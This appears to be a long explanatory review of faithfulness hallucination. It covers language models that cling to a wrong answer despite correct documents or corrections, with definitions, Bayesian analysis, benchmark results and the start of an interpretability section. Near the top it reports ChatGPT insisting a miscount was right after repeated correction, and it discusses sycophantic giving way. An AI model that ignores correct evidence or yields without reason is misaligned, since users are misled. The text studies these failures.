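# Faithfulness hallucination in language models: clinging to an initial answer and rejecting correct input

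## Two kinds of hallucination, and where clinging to a wrong answer belongs

A hallucination in a language model is fluent output that lacks proper support, and there are two kinds. A factuality hallucination conflicts with facts about the world or makes a claim that can't be checked against them. A faithfulness hallucination conflicts with the model's instructions, the material it has to work from, or itself, whether or not it is true. In one form of faithfulness hallucination, a model receives correct information but still answers from what it learned in training or repeats its previous answer.

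*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026), an article on the website Futurism, describes a September 2026 video in which ChatGPT repeats a wrong answer despite being corrected. A content creator who goes by Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen", and it answered three. It then spelled the word aloud, including all four e's, and counted three again. Husk objected about five times that there were four before ChatGPT replied "Alright". When Husk asked whether that meant it agreed, ChatGPT answered, "No, it's still three."

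ChatGPT had wrongly told Husk that it was running on GPT-6. According to an OpenAI employee who replied to the video, the voice mode still used an older model, GPT-Live-1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live*, the launch page from July, describes a system that handles the conversation itself and passes harder questions to a stronger model in the background. It passed nothing on in Husk's conversation, so the clip is not evidence of how well GPT-6 counts letters. Husk asked why a user's objection would not prompt the stronger model to check the answer, and the employee conceded that this was a good point.

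It also doesn't show why the answer stayed the same. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* describes the same tester asking GPT-Live-1 about the same word just after the model's release, and that time it answered two. A fixed false "fact" about the spelling of "seventeen" is therefore an unlikely cause. The model may have miscounted anew at every turn, or its first "three" may have made the later ones more probable. Distinguishing these explanations requires controlled experiments, which take a few basic terms to describe.

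### What a model has to go on

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next; the system picks one, and the choice joins the text on which the next step depends. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, treat the probability of a whole response as a product with one factor for each token:

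$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = p_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times p_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times p_\theta(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2) \times \cdots$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the response, $y_1$, $y_2$ and so on are its tokens in order, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. No term in this product stands for truth. As Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, points out, factual accuracy is not the explicit goal of the procedure. A true answer comes out when training and input have together made it the probable one.

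An answer can draw on two sources of information, each with its own symbol in the formula. The weights $\theta$ hold the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. The input $x$ holds the context, meaning everything the model is given when it answers, including instructions, documents, earlier turns of the conversation and messages from other speakers. The context also includes the model's own earlier answers, so after ChatGPT first said "three", that answer was in the context alongside Husk's "four".

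Before a model reads a document or a correction, it already assigns each possible answer a probability, called the prior. For a question $q$ and a document $d$, the prior for an answer $a$ is $p_\theta(a \mid q)$, and the probability after reading is $p_\theta(a \mid q, d)$. When the context and the model's parametric knowledge support different answers, researchers call this a knowledge conflict. Clinging means that the model's probabilities stay too close to the prior after it reads a correct document or correction.

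Developers often create the conditions for such conflicts on purpose. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component adds passages relevant to the question to the context, so that the model can use information newer or more specialised than its training data. Retrieval is useful only if these passages can change the model's answer.

Language models are usually trained in stages, which Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and it picks up most of its factual knowledge there. Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on instructions paired with suitable responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then trains a second model to predict which responses people prefer, and adjusts the language model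 to produce responses that this second model scores highly. A common alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without the second model.

### From summaries to chatbots

The vocabulary of hallucination developed in research on automatic summarization, where the source is easy to identify. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four written by machines and one by the journalist. Three annotators compared each summary with its article and marked every stretch that the article did not support. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresented material from the article, and extrinsic if it added material that the article did not contain. One system described Sadiq Khan,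 a likely candidate for mayor of London, as a "former London mayor", which is intrinsic. Another correctly gave the year of the election as 2016, which is extrinsic because the article never mentioned the year.

More than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination. Most were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were false. Unfaithful text was therefore usually wrong, but some additions were true, and Maynez and colleagues found no consensus among researchers on whether a true addition is a fault. They thought a summary may draw on background knowledge if that improves it.

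*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) extends the two terms to translation, dialogue and question answering, and rewords their definitions. Output is now intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if it cannot be confirmed or refuted from the source. For example, if an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, a summary that gives 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A statement that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine is extrinsic if the article doesn't mention the subject.

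The new wording changes how to classify the error when a model overrides its source. Suppose a model replaces a date in a document with one from its parametric knowledge. The new date is extrinsic by the 2020 definition because it comes from outside the document, but intrinsic by the 2022 definition because it contradicts the document. Most later work follows Ji and colleagues, so recent papers usually classify answers that contradict the document as intrinsic hallucinations.

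Chatbots strained this scheme, because a chatbot often has no source document and its most common errors are simply errors of fact. Huang and colleagues responded with the division into factuality and faithfulness. Under factuality they put contradictions of known fact (Thomas Edison invented the telephone) and fabrications (the building of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed). Under faithfulness they distinguish three subtypes:

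- Instruction inconsistency. A user asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital of France?", and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris.
- Context inconsistency. A passage places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the model's summary places it in the mountain ranges of central Africa.
- Logical inconsistency. Solving 2x + 3 = 11, the model correctly reaches 2x = 8 and concludes that x = 3.

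The first of these answers is true, since Paris is the capital of France, but it still counts as a hallucination. The two schemes cut across each other. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes that a factuality hallucination can be intrinsic or extrinsic.

The "seventeen" exchange fits two of the subtypes. ChatGPT spelled out four e's and counted three, which is a logical inconsistency. It also kept its answer of three despite a correct message in its context, which is a context inconsistency. Automatic classifiers also have trouble telling these subtypes apart. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) divided hallucinations into eleven types and trained a model to classify them. Its type labels were right about 83% of the time, but it tended to confuse contradictions of the input with contradictions within the output. The two are especially hard to separate in a conversation,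 because what a model writes in one turn becomes part of its input in the next.

### One question and one document in four cells

Factuality and faithfulness work better as two separate tests than as two categories of error. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines a faithfulness hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the source, whether or not it is correct, and a factuality hallucination as output that makes a false claim, regardless of the input. An output can pass or fail each test, so there are four possible combinations.

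A model might be asked "Who founded Google, and when?" and given a one-sentence document that says "Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 2001." The names are right, but the correct year is 1998. The false year comes from an example in *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025). The table sorts possible parts of an answer.

| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
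| Faithful to the document | "Larry Page and Sergey Brin": no hallucination | "In 2001": factuality hallucination |
| Unfaithful to the document | "In 1998": faithfulness hallucination | "Bill Gates": both at once |

Clinging to a wrong answer despite correct input belongs at the bottom right. If the document is correct and the answer contradicts it, the answer is both unfaithful and false. The exceptions are contexts that make no claim about the world. If a user asks about a novel in which the capital of Spain is Seville, and the model answers Madrid, it contradicts its context without stating anything false about the real Spain.

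Few models would make the mistake in the Bill Gates example. Outdated knowledge is a more realistic way to end up in the same cell. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics because its training data end in September 2023. If someone gives that model an accurate report on the 2024 Paris games and it still answers Tokyo, it has repeated its training data accurately, ignored the document and got the answer wrong.

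The bottom-left cell shows a closely related case. A model that answers "1998" when the source says Google began in 2001 has silently corrected a false source, and many users would be grateful. Yet the process behind "1998" may be the same as the process behind "Tokyo". In both cases, parametric knowledge overrides the context, and the result is welcome only when that knowledge is correct. A model that followed every document to the letter would make neither error, but it would repeat false claims such as the 2001 date.

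### Why the label is disputed

Hajji and colleagues reject the split between faithfulness and factuality because, in their view, it treats any factually correct output as faithful, including "1998". This objection doesn't apply to the definitions by Huang and colleagues, under which a true answer can still be unfaithful, and "1998" has its own cell. The objection is stronger against studies that score only correctness. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) define hallucinations as factually incorrect outputs and count every answer that differs from the dataset's reference answer as a hallucination, so they leave out the whole bottom-left cell.

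Simhi and colleagues drew a different distinction, asking whether a model that answered wrongly could have answered correctly, and how certain it was of the wrong answer. They first identified questions that a model answers correctly and consistently when asked directly, then tried other harmless phrasings of the same questions. Some phrasings led the model to answer wrongly, sometimes with high certainty. The questions came without documents, so the study does not measure resistance to correct input, but it does rule out the simplest explanation of confident error, that the model just lacks the right answer.

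Bang and colleagues would judge hallucination only against what the model had access to, meaning its context and its training data, and test truth about the world separately, against an outside source. On this view, the model that answers "Tokyo" without any document is not hallucinating, since the answer agrees with its training data. They also use "extrinsic" for output that does not agree with the training data, while Ji and colleagues use it for output that the source can neither confirm nor refute. Comparing rates of "extrinsic hallucination" across papers therefore requires checking which definition each paper uses. Cossio takes the overlap among such schemes as a sign that researchers are still working out the categories.

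The schemes agree, however, that a model hallucinates when it contradicts its document. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and a model asked where the games took place according to the document answers Paris. They class the answer as an intrinsic hallucination, and add that it may well be factual. Agnimo and colleagues apply the same standard when they use RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which human annotators marked the passages that the supplied context contradicts or fails to support. They count a response as a hallucination if it contains at least one such passage, whether or not the passage is true.

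The distinction matters in practice because a method that catches one kind of error can miss the other. One popular way to detect hallucinations is to have a model answer the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. Hajji and colleagues tested such methods on six open models and found that they worked for extrinsic hallucinations but generally failed on intrinsic ones. One plausible reason is that a model can contradict its document the same way every time, leaving no disagreement to detect. Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 measures of uncertainty on three older and smaller models and found that the link with hallucination was often weak and depended heavily on the task and the model.

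A harder dispute is over what counts as the source. In dialogue, according to Ji and colleagues, the source is the conversation history, outside knowledge supplied to the system, or both. Husk's "four" and ChatGPT's "three" are both part of that history. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, list conflict with the model's own preceding text as a subtype of faithfulness hallucination. Read literally, that definition would count it as a hallucination when a model drops its wrong answer and accepts the correction. Nobody would want to apply it that way, but once the context contains a disagreement, "be consistent with the context" no longer determines which answer the model should give.

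Users are not always right, either. If Husk had insisted on five e's, a model that agreed would have matched the user's message but been wrong. Giving way to a speaker without good reason is sycophancy, the opposite failure, and defining faithfulness as accepting every correction would reward it. Documents raise a milder form of the same problem. Xu and colleagues generally count contradictions of the input as hallucinations, but they count unsupported additions only in tasks that demand strict adherence to the context. Bang and colleagues advise developers to decide, for each application, whether following the instruction or getting the facts right matters more when a source contradicts a well-known fact.

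The label "context inconsistency" therefore fits best where the task makes the source binding, as when a user asks for an answer from a given document. It also fits where the context contains enough to check the correction. "Seventeen" is such a case, because counting the letters settles the matter without relying on Husk's authority. When a user merely asserts a different date for a battle, and the context offers no way to check it, holding firm may be right or wrong, and calling that unfaithful adds little.

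Partly for this reason, some authors avoid the word hallucination here and use "stubbornness" instead, or "self-bias" when a model favours text it generated. Simhi and colleagues mention a related term, "snowballing", for when an initial wrong output leads the model to give further false explanations in its defence. These terms describe a behaviour or suggest a cause for it. "Context inconsistency" refers only to the mismatch between output and input, so it can apply to the same event as any of them.

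"Faithful" also has a second, unrelated use. In research on explanations, a model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Yang and colleagues cover hallucination and explainability in separate chapters, and either kind of faithfulness can occur without the other. A model might name Page and Brin purely from its parametric knowledge and then write that it took the names from the document. Its answer agrees with the document, but its explanation is false. Another might write that it recalls 1998 and is setting the document's date aside, and then answer 1998. Its explanation may be accurate, but its answer is still unfaithful to the document.

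## How learned knowledge competes with what the prompt says

A model that recalls one date and reads another has two sources of information, and either could be wrong. How far it should move towards the document depends on how good its grounds are for its own answer and on how reliable the document is. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, combines the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of one answer divided by the probability of another:

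$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The prior odds are the probability of one answer divided by the probability of another before the model reads the document, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of getting this document if the first answer is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the second is true.

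Suppose a model must choose between Tokyo and Paris as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. Because its training data are out of date, it assigns Tokyo a 95% probability, which makes its prior odds 19 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. It then reads a report that gives Paris, from a source that is right 90% of the time. The source has a 90% chance of giving Paris if that is the true answer and a 10% chance of giving it by mistake if the true answer is Tokyo, so the report favours Paris by 9 to 1. Dividing 19 by 9 leaves odds of about 2.1 to 1 on Tokyo, a probability of 68%, so the model should still answer Tokyo.

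If the source is right 99% of the time, its report favours Paris by 99 to 1. The odds on Tokyo fall from 19 to 1 to 19 to 99, so the model's confidence in Tokyo should drop to 16%. The two answers would be equally likely if the source were right 95% of the time, which matches the model's initial confidence in Tokyo.

So a model can reject a correct document and still be reasoning well, if it has good grounds for trusting its own answer more than the source. Those grounds are often weaker than the example suggests, because most questions have more than two possible answers. Suppose a mistaken source is equally likely to give any of ten wrong cities. The chance of it naming Paris by mistake is then 1%, so the report favours Paris by 90 to 1, and the model should be only 17% sure of Tokyo. This argument doesn't apply to popular misconceptions, because mistaken sources tend to give the same wrong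 answer.

When sources are independent, their odds multiply. Two sources that are each right 90% of the time favour Paris by 81 to 1 even in the two-city case, which leaves Tokyo with a 19% probability. A source that repeats itself adds almost no new evidence. Husk's five objections in the "seventeen" exchange were mostly the same evidence repeated, although each was also another chance to count the letters.

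All this applies to questions about the world. If a user asks which city a report names, the right answer is the city in the report, even if the report is wrong. Many experiments use prompts that don't make clear whether the model should answer about the world or about the text it was given, which makes their results harder to interpret.

### Two faults with the same symptom

A model that follows the rule can still keep a wrong answer too long if its prior is too confident. Suppose that only 70% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right. Its odds on Tokyo should then have started at 70 to 30, and after the report from the 90% source it should be 21% sure of Tokyo, not 68%.

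It can also give the evidence too little weight. A simple way to express this is to raise the likelihood ratio to a power $w$:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times (\text{likelihood ratio})^w$$

With $w = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $w = 0$ the model ignores the document. With $w = 1/2$, a report from the 99% source shifts the odds by a factor of about 10 instead of 99, so the model ends up 66% sure of Tokyo when it should be 16% sure.

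In both cases the model answers Tokyo with about two-thirds confidence, so a researcher can't tell from one wrong answer which fault produced it. They can find out by checking how often the model is right at each level of confidence without a document, then measuring how much its odds move as the document's reliability changes. The difference matters for any repair, because raising $w$ would make an overconfident model give up Tokyo but would also make it give up correct answers when a document is wrong. A weight above 1 is the opposite fault, in which weak evidence overturns a well-founded answer.

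There is some evidence that models are overconfident in what they learned in training. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news. Without documents, GPT-4o gave its answers an average probability of 68% and got 47% of them right. Llama 3 gave its answers an average probability of 73% and got 23% right. Part of the gap between probability and accuracy comes from the measure, because these probabilities are averages per token, which run higher than the probability of a whole answer.

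### Measuring how far a context moves an answer

Counting changed answers is a crude way to measure the effect of a document, since a drop in confidence from 95% to 68% may leave the answer as it was. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, therefore compare the model's whole distribution of probabilities over answers. For a context $c$ and a question $q$ about some entity, such as a person or a country, they define the persuasion score of the context as

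$$\psi(c, q) = \sum_a p_\theta(a \mid q, c) \, \log \frac{p_\theta(a \mid q, c)}{p_\theta(a \mid q)}$$

For each possible answer $a$, the formula divides the answer's probability with the context by its probability without it and takes the logarithm. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each answer by its probability with the context. The result is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A context that leaves the probabilities unchanged scores 0. In the Olympic example, if the model followed Bayes' rule, the report from the 90% source would score 0.37 nats and the report from the 99% source would score 2.08.

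The susceptibility score belongs to the question about an entity. It is the average persuasion score over all contexts, weighted by the probability $p(c)$ of each:

$$\chi(q) = \sum_c p(c) \, \psi(c, q) = H(A \mid q) - H(A \mid q, C)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the answers $A$. The score is therefore the average reduction in uncertainty from knowing the context $C$. It is 0 if contexts make no difference, and it reaches its maximum, $H(A \mid q)$, if the context determines the answer. The second equality holds only if the baseline $p_\theta(a \mid q)$ is the model's answer distributions averaged over all contexts, which may differ from its answer distribution with no context.

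Du and colleagues expected a model's answers about familiar entities to be less susceptible to the prompt. A model has learned a great deal about Harry and Voldemort before it reads "Harry hugged Voldemort", but it has little information about Susie and Alia beyond the sentence "Susie hugged Alia". They tested Pythia, a family of open research models, on 122 kinds of question about real and invented entities. In a version with 6.9 billion weights, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 kinds when the question was open-ended, and for 61 when it was a yes-or-no question. Susceptibility also tended to be lower for entities that appeared more often alongside the answer in the training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

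That tendency is reasonable, because wide exposure to a fact is usually a good reason to be confident in it. The effect of assertive wording is harder to defend, because a mistaken writer can use it as easily as a correct one. Adding "Definitely" to a statement made it more persuasive for most yes-or-no questions, but for few open ones.

Du and colleagues calculated their scores from the probabilities of the next token instead of whole answers, so the scores can't distinguish two answers that begin with the same token. The persuasion score also doesn't show which answer a context favours. If a model is evenly divided between two answers, a document that moves it to 90% on the right one gets the same score as a document that moves it to 90% on the wrong one. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a targeted persuasion score, which measures how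 far a context shifts the model's original distribution towards a chosen target. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability has to move and how far.

### From doctored passages to real documents

Early experiments suggested that models cling to what they have learned. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced the answer with another name, date or number. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917, and a model that reads faithfully should answer that the United States fought Taiwan in the First World War. They trained T5, a Google model, to answer questions from passages, and tested it on questions that it had answered correctly from the original text. Their summary measure is the memorization ratio:

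$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the model gives the original answer and $p_s$ the share in which it gives the substitute.

Models trained on Natural Questions, a collection of search queries, gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and models trained on NewsQA, which has questions about news articles, did so up to 75% of the time. The ratio was higher for larger models. On questions that were in the training set, or whose answers were, it rose from below 15% for a model with 60 million weights to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. For the standard version trained on Natural Questions, the ratio was about 30% on the training questions but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared in training, so much of what the model repeated was answers it had memorised while learning this task.

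Some of this clinging was also sensible. When the substitution put words where a number or date belonged, the model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training. It also kept the original answer more often if its training had paired questions with less relevant passages. Such training teaches a model to treat passages as weak evidence, with a low likelihood ratio.

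Swapping one name for another in a text can leave clues that the text was altered. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentence in which London replaces Washington D.C. as the capital of the USA, but the mention of the Washington Monument is unchanged. ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. To remove such clues, Xie and colleagues first had each model answer a question and write a supporting passage from memory. They then had ChatGPT write a new, coherent passage supporting a different answer. One of these passages describes Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, and mentions a royal palace and a listing on the French government's website.

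One study tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. When given doctored passages, the models mostly kept their own answers, as in earlier work. When a coherent passage was the only evidence, they mostly switched; *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports a rate of about 96%. Because the study compared both kinds of passage, it is fairly direct evidence that the quality of the text accounts for much of the difference.

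When the models received one passage supporting their original answer and one opposing it, they tended to keep that answer. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Under Bayes' rule, however, two equally reliable passages that support opposite answers cancel out, so the model should return to its prior belief. Keeping the answer is a bias only if the model discounts the opposing passage more than the supporting one.

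The effect of plausibility is also a matter of degree. In *ClashEval*, Wu and colleagues altered the answers in documents by set amounts, and models generally followed a document less often the further its answer lay from the truth. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It switched to the correct 30 mg when the document gave 30, and to a wrong 45 mg when the document gave 45, but stayed at 20 when the document gave 3 or 300. Models also generally followed a document less often when their own answer had been more probable. Where this effect was strongest, a rise of 10 percentage points in that probability went with a fall of 4.5 points in the rate of following the document.

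Both tendencies are in the direction Bayes' rule requires. But on a dataset that Wu and colleagues deliberately filled with errors, GPT-4o still replaced a correct answer with the document's false one 61% of the time. A model that usually receives accurate documents would reasonably rely on them more than these documents warranted.

*Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) reversed the usual design by testing whether models correct a wrong answer when given a real document that contains the right one. The study used questions from six question-answering datasets that a model got wrong on its own, excluding those where the model's answer did not actually conflict with the document. Three open models, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, rarely clung to their wrong answers, keeping them in 0.1%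 to 6.2% of cases, depending on the dataset.

In Llama 2 7B and Mixtral, about 77% of the answers became correct, and about 21% changed to another answer that the automatic scoring marked wrong. Kortukov and colleagues checked 100 of the latter by hand and found that many were not misreadings, since 42 had the wrong format and 23 were correct. Careless scoring can also make a model seem stubborn. When they required an exact match in wording and skipped the check for a real conflict, the share of Llama 2 answers that seemed to resist the document rose from 1.4% to 7.3% on Natural Questions.

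In the remaining failures, the document often mentioned the model's wrong answer. In one document, Coldplay headlined the Super Bowl 50 halftime show, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. A model that had named Beyoncé as the main performer from memory named her again when given this document. Mentioning the wrong answer raised the rate at which Llama 2 7B kept that answer by 4 to 11 percentage points.

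Documents that mention several candidates may simply be harder to read, so Kortukov and colleagues tested the effect directly by appending the model's wrong answer to the document after the words "Unrelated text". On one dataset, the share of wrong answers that Llama 2 kept rose from 0.4% to 12%. Text labelled as unrelated is not evidence for an answer, so this effect is a clear fault in how the model weighs what it reads. But blanking out the wrong answer where it occurred naturally reduced the rate of clinging by less than 2 percentage points, and the share of correct answers mostly fell slightly too. Some cases that look like attachment to a prior are therefore due to poor reading.

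### Results from newer models

Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies seem to contradict each other because they mix three situations, or "regimes". In the first, the model gets a document and a question, and the result depends most on how convincing the document is. In the second, the context also contains the model's own answer, and the result depends most on how strong the model's knowledge is. In the third, the instructions specify which source to use.

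To test this, Jeripity Venkata gave five models a false statement contradicting the known answer to each of 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works. For the second regime, the model's earlier answer appeared as its own turn in the conversation, and the user then wrote that a new source disagreed. For the third, 100 of the questions came with an instruction to use only the document or only the model's knowledge. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false statement.

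| Model | Statement and question only | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

When told to use only the document, all five models did so essentially every time. That one line of instruction changed the results more than anything else in the study. It also makes it hard to attribute the results in the first column to credulity, because someone who writes a statement directly before a question may mean it as a premise, and a model that answers accordingly is doing what was asked.

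The second column fits the idea that models resist contradiction more when their knowledge is stronger. With its own answer in the conversation, GPT-5.5 followed the false statement in 95% of cases for obscure subjects and 71% for well-known ones, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Llama 4's rate fell from 85% for obscure subjects to 54% for well-known ones, while Gemini's hardly differed. DeepSeek's overall figure is low partly because it hedged, adopting neither answer in a quarter of its replies. But the set-up added both the model's earlier answer and the remark that a new source disagreed, so the drop from the first column doesn't isolate the effect of either. Jeripity Venkata also didn't vary how convincing the statements were, so the evidence for that part of the theory is still the comparison by Xie and colleagues.

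Longer writing gives a model more chances to add its own knowledge, though the newest evidence of this is mild. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (September 2026), Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues had nine open-weight models turn structured data into sentences. Each item was a set of subject-relation-object facts drawn from Czech and Slovak local knowledge. Some versions were true, some were made false by swapping names and numbers, and some used invented names. Another model, Kimi K3, scored each output's faithfulness to the data from 1 to 5.

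False data lowered the average score by 0.049 points, and invented data by 0.030. The two largest models averaged 4.94 with true data and 4.92 with false data. In one of the individual failures, Llama 4 Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain and wrote the historically correct 1620, although its instructions were to preserve every value. Explicitly telling the models to treat the data as authoritative barely changed the average.

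Even the small loss may not be real. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which agreed less well with human annotators, estimated the loss at 0.177 when it scored the same outputs. Kimi scored texts based on true data more generously than the humans did, by a margin several times larger than the loss. The data also provide a weaker test than the title suggests. When asked to sort the items into true, false and fictional, the models were right between 33% and 54% of the time, while guessing would give 33%. A model that doesn't know the true fact can't substitute it for the false one, so the study shows more about obscure facts than about firmly held ones.

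Models also resist real retrieved documents less than artificial ones. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025), the write-up of a keynote at the information-retrieval conference ECIR, summarises work on DRUID, a dataset that pairs claims with evidence found for them on the web. This evidence rarely contradicted a model's knowledge outright, and synthetic datasets exaggerated how often models move away from what a document supports. Models made more use of documents that closely resembled the query and of pages from fact-checkers, which tend to be direct and assertive. They were less faithful to long documents. No single feature predicted failure. When a model neglects a retrieved document, the document's length or style may therefore contribute as much as the model's prior knowledge.

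### Most experiments plant a false document

Outside the work on real documents, most of these experiments give a false document to a model that knows, or may know, the truth. For example, *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) asked school science questions, such as why a branch floats on water, and supplied long passages supporting a wrong answer, in this case that wood is magnetic. GPT-4o got 96.3% of the questions right without a passage. When it was given the passages and told to use only the information in them, it gave the answer they supported 47.5% of the time. This failure to follow the instruction is a faithfulness hallucination by the definitions used here. But because the passages contradict elementary science, the result does not show how often GPT-4o would reject a correct passage.

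There are two reasons to expect the second rate to be lower. True documents are usually more plausible than false ones, and models tend to hold true answers more firmly than false ones. Jeripity Venkata found this difference in firmness with Llama 4. When a single message contained the model's earlier answer followed by the false statement, the model abandoned its answer in 83% of cases where that answer had been wrong, but in only 57% where it had been right. The other four models showed no significant difference.

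*ClashEval* includes cases where only the document is right and cases where only the model is right, which allows a direct comparison. The table gives percentages for each kind of case.

| Model | Kept a wrong answer against a correct document | Kept a right answer against a false document | Gave up a right answer for a false one in the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.2 | 58.5 | 31.3 |
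| Claude Sonnet | 5.1 | 43.6 | 40.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.4 | 38.8 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 32.7 | 60.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.7 | 23.7 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3 | 4.1 | 20.8 | 52.9 |

Treating the middle column as a measure of clinging to errors would overestimate the problem at least fourfold. These 2024 models gave up a correct answer far more often than they clung to a wrong one. They also resisted some false documents because the values were absurd, such as a dose ten times too high, so the middle column reflects good judgement as well as attachment to a prior.

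The same data show a trade-off between the two failures. Wu and colleagues tried a correction that chooses between the model's answers with and without the document by comparing its confidence in each. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62% to 75%, mostly by keeping correct answers when the document was false, but it also roughly quadrupled the rate at which the system wrongly kept the model's own answer.

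When they failed to use a correct document, five of the six models were more likely to give a new answer than to repeat their prior one. The same thing happened when Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the correct one. Claude Opus's accuracy fell from 94% to 84%, but the share of wrong prior answers that it kept rose only from 4.2% to 6.7%. Most of the additional errors were new answers, which suggests that the model had trouble finding the right passage.

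Facts from after the end of training offer another direct test, because the document is right and the model can't know the answer. *ClashEval* includes 238 questions on news stories from March 2024. The six models got between 6% and 11% right without the article and between 91% and 97% with it. However, these questions mostly ask for figures that the models had never seen, and GPT-4o was less confident on them than on most other subjects. Since it is easier to learn a new fact than to replace an old one, a harder test would give a model accurate recent reports about facts that it learned correctly but that have since changed, such as who holds an office.

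One result suggests that facts that change over time could cause more trouble. Augenstein describes DynamicQA, a dataset that separates these facts from permanent and disputed ones. Contexts moved the models' answers less on changeable facts than on permanent ones. Bayes' rule would suggest the reverse, since a model has less reason to be sure of something that changes often. The measure could be partly responsible, because a persuasion score is lower when a model has already spread its probability over several answers. According to Jeripity Venkata, though, that spread had almost no correlation with persuasion in the DynamicQA data. The study used manipulated contexts, so it too does not show how models respond to a true report that a fact has changed.

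## What happens inside the network when the two conflict

Because a model's answer shows only which source it followed, researchers trace the calculation inside the network to find out how, then change parts of it to see whether the answer changes. Most use very short prompts. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model has to supply the next word, which would be "Italy" if it follows the context and "France" if it follows its parametric knowledge.

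### One prompt, layer by layer

Today's language models are mostly transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019). Each layer then adds to every token's vector twice, once through attention and once through a feed-forward layer:

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

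Here $x_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what attention adds, and $m_i^l$ is what the feed-forward layer adds. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the network rescales the vector at the final position and compares it with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score called the logit, and a token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

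Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads working in parallel, and a single head adds

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W$$

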